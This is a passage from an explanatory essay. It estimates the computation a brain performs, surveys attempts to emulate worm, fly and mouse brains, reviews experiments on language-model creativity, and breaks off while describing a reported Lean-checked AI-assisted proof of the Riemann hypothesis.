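| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity in the separate parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ |
| Metabolome | The chemicals inside the cells as well | $10^{25}$ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | $10^{43}$ |

The table covers twenty-eight orders of magnitude. Nearly all of that spread comes from not knowing which details a brain needs to work as it does, rather than from uncertainty about the number of synapses. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation expected the required level of detail to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

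Even for a similar level of detail, the method of counting matters. A program that updates $10^{15}$ synapses every millisecond makes $10^{18}$ updates per second. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second at an average synapse, so his count is at least a thousand times lower. (He also notes that the $10^{18}$ in the table looks too low by its own method. At ten operations per update it would be $10^{19}$.)

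Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. If you can find out how many bricks do the work of that much steel, you know how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Likewise, a human-level machine might need much less computing power than any estimate based on the brain.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules of heat at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can perform at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. (Carlsmith cites a somewhat higher figure from Anders Sandberg, $2 \times 10^{22}$.) Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

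### How complicated is a single neuron?

Carlsmith's least compute-intensive model treats a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites do more, and some of their branches produce their own spikes. To test how much this matters, David Beniaguev and colleagues sent random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the modeled neuron would fire. In the version they published in 2021, they needed a network of five to eight layers. When they left out the currents from NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

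Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network in their 2020 preprint requires. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond, or $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one neuron. Simulating $10^{11}$ neurons this way would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, two million times his best guess of $10^{15}$.

Beniaguev and colleagues expected that someone would find a smaller network, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues did. They designed an artificial neuron with built-in memory that matched the same cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters. If each parameter takes two operations per millisecond, this is about $2 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s per neuron, or $2 \times 10^{18}$ for a brain. The estimate fell by a factor of a thousand for the same neuron, so the larger figure mostly reflected the inefficiency of the network imitating it.

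Carlsmith similarly argues that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. The brain's energy use supports his point. If a neuron performed $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second, its share of the brain's 20 watts, $2 \times 10^{-10}$ watts, would provide $10^{-20}$ joules per operation. That is only about three times the minimum energy for erasing a single bit, and ordinary arithmetic on numbers many bits long would take much more.

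The branching shape of dendrites may also limit what they add to the cost. Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's funder and now heads Anthropic, suggested this argument. Suppose a simple neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that costs 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. Now give it ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies the function, and let the cell body combine the ten results in the same way. The total is

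$$10 \times (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1{,}120,$$

which is only 11 per cent more. The saving is smaller than it looks, however. The example charges for every input at every step, while Carlsmith's budget charges only for spikes. If a computer had to update a hundred branches every millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, the total could rise a hundredfold.

In Carlsmith's view, dendrites probably remain the largest uncertainty about what it takes to reproduce a neuron's firing. Both imitation experiments copied a computer model of a cell, and a living cell may do things the model leaves out. Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once to check.

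### Chips, data centres and a human lifetime

When Carlsmith wrote, a chip costing about \$10,000 could perform $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about \$1 billion, could perform $4 \times 10^{17}$. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia AI chip, exceeds $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has a capacity of more than $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. That is more than enough for Carlsmith's whole range and for a spiking network, but only about a twentieth of the highest estimate based on single neurons and far too little for the metabolome.

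*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are memory and the links between chips. The report estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which one Blackwell Ultra chip can easily supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip has 0.288. If a human brain needed one byte for each of its $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the weights alone would fill between 350 and 3,500 of these chips. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recreated the wiring at every step.

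A trained system also has to learn before it can do anything, so it is natural to compare its training with a human upbringing. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds. At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain gets through

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

by the age of thirty. A thousand chips that each sustained $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would finish the same number of operations in about twelve days. Meta reported using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 language model in 2024, or thirty-eight such lifetimes. With the ends of Carlsmith's range in place of his best guess, it comes to 3,800 lifetimes or to less than half of one.

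If $10^{15}$ is roughly right, Meta used far more computation to train Llama 3.1 than a person uses in growing up, yet few people would say the model can do most of what a thirty-year-old can. Part of the explanation may be that the lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which gives babies a head start in learning. Brains may also learn better than current networks do.

### Speed, power and words

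Computer hardware is much faster than neurons. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while optical cables between chips carry them at about 200 million. A chip runs through more than a billion cycles per second, while an average neuron fires at most once. The brain compensates with roughly $10^{14}$ synapses working in parallel. People think with slow neurons, so speed matters less to whether machines can reach human-level intelligence than to claims about how far they could exceed it.

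Brains are far more energy-efficient than chips. A Blackwell Ultra uses up to about 1,400 watts, seventy times as much as a brain, and the 350 chips that might hold a brain's synapses would use about 490 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about \$49 an hour. That is more than most people earn but less than many specialists charge, so the inefficiency might limit how many such machines people ran without stopping them from running any.

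The difference in learning data is just as large. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and asking questions, though blind children learn to speak fluently too. The gap supports Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that take in the whole internet. It is evidence that more efficient ways of learning exist, since brains use one. But it doesn't show that less efficient training must fail, because a developer with enough text may not need to be efficient.

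### The worm

One way to build a program that works like a brain is to copy a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

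The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to start with, as it is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, pieced together from several worms. Later maps showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011. Its worm can crawl, but it doesn't follow smells, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none from the senses. Stephen Larson, who works on the project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

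BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, and researchers adjusted the synapses until the neural activity resembled recordings from live worms. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, as real ones do, and removing its synapses impairs its forward movement. The model still omits more than half of the nervous system and reproduces no other behaviour.

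The worm is hard to simulate partly because its wiring diagram shows where signals can go but not what they do. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The activity often took routes that the wiring diagram would not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes them.

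Other researchers have tried to learn the worm's neural activity from data, without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks that could predict brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Computing power does not limit any of this work, since an ordinary home computer can run a worm simulation. Yet forty years after White's map, nobody has a simulation that behaves like a worm in general.

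### The fruit fly

Fruit flies have hundreds of times as many neurons, but the work on them has gone better in one respect. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Researchers had cut the brain into thousands of very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced the neurons from slice to slice, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

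Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and each connection excites or inhibits depending on the chemical the sending neuron probably uses. They set only one number by hand, a scale for the strength of all synapses. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model then matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, such as which neurons respond to a taste. It also correctly predicted that one little-understood group of neurons suppresses feeding.

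This is impressive for such a simple model, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about some circuits. But the tests mostly concerned two of the best-understood behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons stay silent unless someone stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire on their own. It leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn, although real flies remember being rejected by a mate. (The favourable account in the 2025 report isn't fully independent, since Shiu is one of its authors.)

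In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder's claim that it was the first "whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The simulated fly walks, cleans itself and drinks. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into electrical input for sensory neurons and reads the output from a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Two types control turning, one sets the walking speed and one extends the mouthpart. The brain model therefore issues commands such as "turn" and "speed up", and a separate layer of software turns them into movement. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation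 of a fruit fly* reports that, at the time of the announcement, Eon had released code only for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, and not for the link to the body.

That link matters because it can produce most of the behavior without anyone noticing. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked much like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a program for walking on six of them, and the trained network must have supplied the skill. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a copied brain is in control, though the experiment doesn't show that Eon's fly works the same way.

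The same problem appeared in public demonstrations a few months later. Janelia Research Campus had released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons including the nerve cord that controls the legs. Hobbyists then posted videos in which the connectome seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most of them did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber player had memorized one song, made little use of visual input and failed on other songs.

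### Mice and people

The largest dense map of a mammal's brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The team had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, and artificial neural networks trained on such recordings can predict how the neurons respond to new videos. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, these networks are simulations, because they reproduce the responses but not their causes. Even a well-mapped piece of visual cortex does nothing on its own that could be compared with a mouse's behaviour.

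The largest comparable map of a human brain also covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

The cost of mapping is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at \$16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about \$100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that put a full mouse connectome at up to seventeen years and between \$7 billion and \$21 billion for human checking alone. The article estimates that five years and \$100 million would now be enough, thanks to gels that expand the tissue, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. That is about \$1.40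 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At that price a human connectome would cost about \$140 billion, and at \$100 per neuron it would cost \$10 trillion.

Nobody has mapped a mouse brain at the new price. Eon plans to emulate one within two years of its fly, which looks very optimistic because worm models still leave out most of what worms do. A finished map would also lack much of what a model needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little about its chemistry, and researchers can record from only about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, or around 1 per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from whole mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals until scientists find rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then applying those rules to larger brains. Scientists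 do not know whether such rules exist or whether they would carry over from a fly to a mouse.

### Why processing power doesn't supply the program

According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom projected in 2008 that supercomputers would be fast enough for a spiking model of the human brain by about 2019. The American supercomputer Frontier passed the required $10^{18}$ FLOP/s in 2022, only a few years later than projected. Researchers have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons, and nobody has a map of a human brain's real connections. These runs therefore tested the computers and could not reproduce anyone's thinking.

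FLOP/s measures how fast a machine can calculate, but what the machine does depends on its program. The same chip can forecast the weather, play chess or multiply random numbers. The brain's program is especially hard to extract. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor of a type used in 1970s computers. They could observe and alter every part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. The methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information, although engineers understand it completely.

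The other way to get a program is to train one. Processing power does help with this, but training takes much more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that classifies an image with $10^{10}$ operations but took $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. Hardware that can run a human-level system may therefore be far too weak to train one. The amount of training needed depends on the method and the data, and can't be calculated from measurements of brains.

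If Carlsmith is roughly right, people probably already have enough processing power to run a human-level machine. But if the brain's abilities depend on chemistry inside its cells, copying a brain might take $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the capacity of the data centre described above, and emulation would be out of reach for a long time. That would not necessarily prevent people from training a network to do the same work in another way.

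## Experiments on machine creativity

A machine that could do the cognitive work people do would have to come up with new ideas, and many people doubt that any machine can. Ada Lovelace expressed this doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do.

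Turing discussed Lovelace's objection in 1950. He thought the evidence she had justified what she wrote, but didn't show that no machine could originate anything. Some people go further and say that machines never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't come from something they were taught or from following well-known principles. Others say that machines never surprise us. He answered that they often surprised him, usually because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. The claim that machines never surprise us assumes that anyone who knows a fact sees all of its consequences at once. But someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move, so a programmer may learn something from their own program when it finds that move.

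Turing also proposed machines that learn, whose teachers would often not know what was going on inside them. Language models are machines of this kind. People choose their training data and goal, but this does not tell them to write a particular poem, just as a school curriculum does not tell a student to write one. Surprising someone is not enough to show creativity, however, since a program that prints random letters is also unpredictable but produces nothing of value.

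### Novelty, value and three kinds of creativity

For this reason psychologists usually define creativity as the ability to produce work that is both novel and useful. As *The interplay between spontaneous and controlled processing in creative cognition* explains, work is useful if it suits its social context, so a joke counts if people find it funny. The philosopher Margaret Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had. A child who rediscovers a theorem is creative only in the first sense. Even that sense is hard to apply to a language model, because the idea may have been in its training data.

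Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas, as physicists did when they compared the atom to a solar system. The second is to explore a space of ideas whose rules are fixed, as a composer does by writing another fugue. The third is to transform the space by changing a rule, which makes previously unthinkable ideas possible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

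Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) review research up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. They judge that current language models mostly combine, explore to a limited extent, and show almost no sign of transforming anything. The hard part of transformation is recognising which of the many possible rule changes lead to something interesting. Changing a rule is easy for a program, although Lovelace's objection is most plausible for transformation because a machine's makers might seem to fix the space it works in.

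### Creative thought in the brain

Neuroscientists associate creative thinking with two large brain networks. The default-mode network is active during spontaneous thought, such as daydreaming, and seems to supply associations. The executive-control network directs attention and helps people judge ideas against a goal. *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production* (Beaty, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to show that activity in hubs of the two networks became more closely coupled while people did a task that required many different ideas.

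Electrical stimulation can show that a brain network helps to produce ideas, which scans alone cannot do. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake while removing a brain tumour to locate areas needed for speech. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* reports tests during such operations, in which an electrical current disrupted small areas of cortex while patients thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Patients did worse when the current reached a part of the default network identified in earlier scans. Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, also attribute a causal role to this network.

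These findings describe one process that generates candidate ideas and another that directs and evaluates them. Engineers can build systems that do both, so none of the findings involves a process that a machine could not have. The stimulation studies show that human brains need a certain network for this task, but not that every creative system needs one like it.

Some psychologists argue that creativity also requires emotion, subjective experience or the freedom to choose one's own goals. Huang and colleagues set out a similar case against calling language models creative: the models have no intentions, don't consciously evaluate their ideas and have no bodies. Like Searle's Chinese room argument, these points aren't about how well a machine can perform, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluation doesn't have to be conscious to improve performance. A program can evaluate code it has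 written by running it and discarding what fails. The objection about goals matters more for the experiments below, because a person set the task in all of them.

### Ten unrelated words

In the divergent association task, people list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software scores the list using numerical representations of words, or vectors, which are close together for words that appear in similar contexts. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors of two words, the score is

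$$100 \times \text{average of } \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

over all pairs. The usual version takes the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. "Cat" and "dog" lower the score, while "cat" and "treaty" raise it. Scores mostly fall between 50 and 100.

In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Ding reported that GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people on this test. A much larger study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compared the scores of 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex, with 500 answers from each of a range of models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the human average. GPT-4 did best in the main comparison, and when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely, its average exceeded 72 per cent of human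 scores. No model reached the average of the top half of the people, and the top tenth were further ahead.

These two results are compatible. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can beat more than 70 per cent of people and still fall short of that average. Whether these models were above human level on this task depends on the standard, since they outperformed a typical adult but not the most creative tenth of people.

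The models also repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, used "ocean" in more than 90 per cent, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. At higher temperatures GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher, which counts against the idea that its scores came from simply hitting on one good list.

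A bigger problem is that the test measures distance between words and ignores value. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares models with two deliberately uncreative programs. One picks words at random from a dictionary database, and the other uses the scoring method to search for words that are far apart. A high score is informative for people because those who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests. Children who do well on similar tasks have also tended to have more successful careers in the arts and sciences, according to *Creativity and the default network*. Nobody has established that a model's score predicts anything comparable.

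Newer and larger models do not seem to be improving quickly on this test. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion adjustable parameters. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points on average. That is less than a quarter of the standard deviation among the 26,585 people in their comparison group, and the gains shrank as models grew. The same happened when the models wrote film synopses. This is evidence that size alone won't keep raising scores of this kind. It is weaker evidence about other ways to improve a model, such as training it to judge its own ideas.

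Results on other short tasks conflict, as the comparisons listed in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) show. One reason is that testers often don't limit how many ideas a model can produce. Huang and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-4 beat 151 people on every measure of divergent thinking, but the researchers had let it give as many answers as it could, then sampled from them to match the number each person gave. When other researchers limited the model from the start to the number of ideas a person would give, its lead was moderate. In another experiment, ChatGPT's interpretations of ambiguous drawings were more varied on average, but raters found the human ones more creative, and the best people's answers beat the model's best.

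Models have done worse at writing. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' comparison, people's haikus and film synopses covered more distant ideas than GPT-4's did. These people probably had more writing practice than average, since their work came from a poetry site and a film database. The same article cites a study in which stories by language models passed creative-writing tests three to ten times less often than stories by professionals.

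### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Someone usually has to try a new idea to find out whether it has value. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in language processing review research proposals without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the program looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Many people took this as evidence that language models were already better than researchers at coming up with ideas.

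Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of the proposals. They assigned each researcher an anonymous idea at random within topics the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results blind. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

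| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas. Poorer execution doesn't seem to explain this, because reviewers judged both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average rating. Reviewers had to guess whether a method would work until they saw the experimental results, which revealed weaknesses that fluent writing had hidden in the proposals.

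The human ideas scored higher in the end, but the evidence that they were better is weak. When each project is counted once, none of the final differences is statistically significant. Some become significant when each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about which source produces better ideas. The experiment shows clearly that the early ratings were too favorable to the program, but it leaves open whether the program's ideas were worse than the experts' or about as good, which would itself be remarkable for a 2024 model.

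Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related, which casts doubt on any study that only rates ideas, including those that use language models as judges. Huang and colleagues describe one such test, in which more than 40 models propose scientific ideas on 1,180 keywords. The models' scores on it had little relation to their scores on general tests, but nobody tried out the ideas.

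### Many models, similar answers

An average rating can also hide that a model keeps producing the same idea. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. Individually, the models did as well as people or better, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This held when the researchers compared only models from seven different developers, so shared design among models from the same developer doesn't fully explain the similarity. Asking the models to be more creative helped slightly.

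In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for slogans, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into a vector to measure how similar two answers were, with 1 as the highest similarity. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between answers from different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models produced the same motto word for word. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river.

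The figures look extreme because randomly paired answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues say that this range is a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request share a topic, length and style, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

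Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 more recent models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and that nobody had collected human answers to the same request. They tried to collect some, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, so their study is better evidence that models resemble one another more than people do, although it used short tests and older models.

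Better instructions reduce repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Sameness of ideas matters more to what many machines can do together than to whether one machine can match one person. Suppose each of a hundred researchers has a 1 per cent chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. If they all have the same idea, the chance is still 1 per cent. A hundred copies of one model may be closer to the second case, unless their instructions, information or training differ enough to give them different ideas.

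### Is there a ceiling at 0.25?

David Cropley, an engineer who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, thinks that language models face a fixed limit. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025) he argues that one can calculate the limit in advance from how they produce text. A model chooses each word according to the probability it assigns to the possible continuations. Cropley treats a probable word as effective, because it fits, and an improbable one as novel. If $p$ is effectiveness and novelty is $1-p$, then creativity, as the product of the two, is

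$$C = p(1-p).$$

"Mat" might have a probability of 0.9 after "the cat sat on the", which gives it a creativity of 0.09. "Harpsichord", with a probability of 0.001, has a creativity of about 0.001. The product $p(1-p)$ is highest when $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas*, Cropley places this value at the threshold between amateur and professional creativity. The University of South Australia (2025) quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture that can generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns".

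The algebra is correct, but the 0.25 cap on creativity depends entirely on the assumption that novelty equals one minus effectiveness. If an idea can score high on both, their product can reach 1. The standard definition of creativity requires work to be both novel and useful. If the two were opposites, the cap would apply to human creativity too.

Cropley can apply the assumption to machines alone only if the probability a model gives a word measures how effective the word is. But that probability measures how strongly the model expects the word, and an unexpected word can be exactly the right one. For example, a step in a proof can be valid even if few people would have thought of it. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated novelty and effectiveness separately. The AI ideas were ahead on both before the experiments and behind on both afterwards. Neither result looks like a fixed trade-off between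 novelty and effectiveness.

The formula also gives strange results for anything longer than a word. If each word of a hundred-word poem has a probability of 0.5, each word has the maximum creativity of 0.25. But the whole poem has a probability of $0.5^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, so it would have almost no effectiveness or creativity, and the same would be true of a hundred-word parking notice. Readers judge a poem as a whole, and a poem made of ordinary words can be original.

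Finally, a model can attempt the same problem many times. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an original solution that works, and a reliable test can recognise such solutions. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having found at least one is more than 99 per cent. Developers can then train the model on its successes, which makes such answers more probable without making them worse.

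Cropley is right that the two qualities are in tension. Huang and colleagues also note that a model's most likely output is rarely its most novel, and that raising the temperature makes output more varied but less coherent. This is a good reason to expect bland answers from a model asked only to continue a text, but it does not limit what a system can achieve by generating many ideas and testing them.

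### Work that takes years or changes the rules

Experiments that collect finished lists or proposals don't test whether people or machines can change course as they work. The word-list test takes less than four minutes. Si and colleagues' study went much further than most, but even there the program's part ended with the proposal, and people did the hundred hours of work that followed. Creative work outside the laboratory often depends on changing course, as when a novelist throws away a draft or a scientist notices that a failed experiment has raised a better question than the one it was meant to answer.

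Creativity that transforms a field is even harder to test, because raters judge new work by the standards they already have. Many critics mocked the Impressionists' first exhibition in 1874, and a panel of them would have rated the paintings poorly. A panel today might well dismiss equally unfamiliar work by a language model as a mistake. The lack of evidence for this kind of creativity in Huang and colleagues' review is therefore partly to be expected given the methods, though it gives no reason to think that models have the ability. Mathematical and scientific results found with AI are easier to judge, since experts can check whether a result is correct and whether anyone had found it before.

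## Machine discoveries as evidence of originality

A reported discovery, like a medical case report on a single patient, can prove that something happens but gives little idea of how often. The people who report discoveries choose which ones to report, and many work for the company that built the system. How much a discovery shows about machine originality therefore depends on what the machine and the people each contributed, who checked the result, and how much of it was already known.

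The best-known early case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win. The program had learned partly from records of human games, and it estimated the chance that a person would play the move at about one in ten thousand. It played the move anyway because its search rated the resulting position highly. People built the program and supplied the games, but nobody suggested the move. The move was exploration in Boden's sense because it kept to the rules of Go and didn't transform the game's space of ideas. Yates (2026) thinks that mathematics may have had its own "Move 37 moment" in November 2026 (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

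### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

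The product on the right runs over the prime numbers, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. Riemann extended it to complex numbers. It is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below $x$ stays close to a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that for $x$ of a million or more, the error is at most $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x / 8\pi$, which is about 550 when $x$ is a million.

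Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The proof was a library of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, written in a language called Lean. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Many other theorems in number theory depend on this hypothesis.

### What "checked in Lean" means

The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. A proof in Lean spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that having one program check another's work isn't circular here, because Claude is a statistical system while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. A working kernel will reject a fluent but wrong argument that might get past a tired referee.

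Even so, the phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to test such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after answering his four questions:

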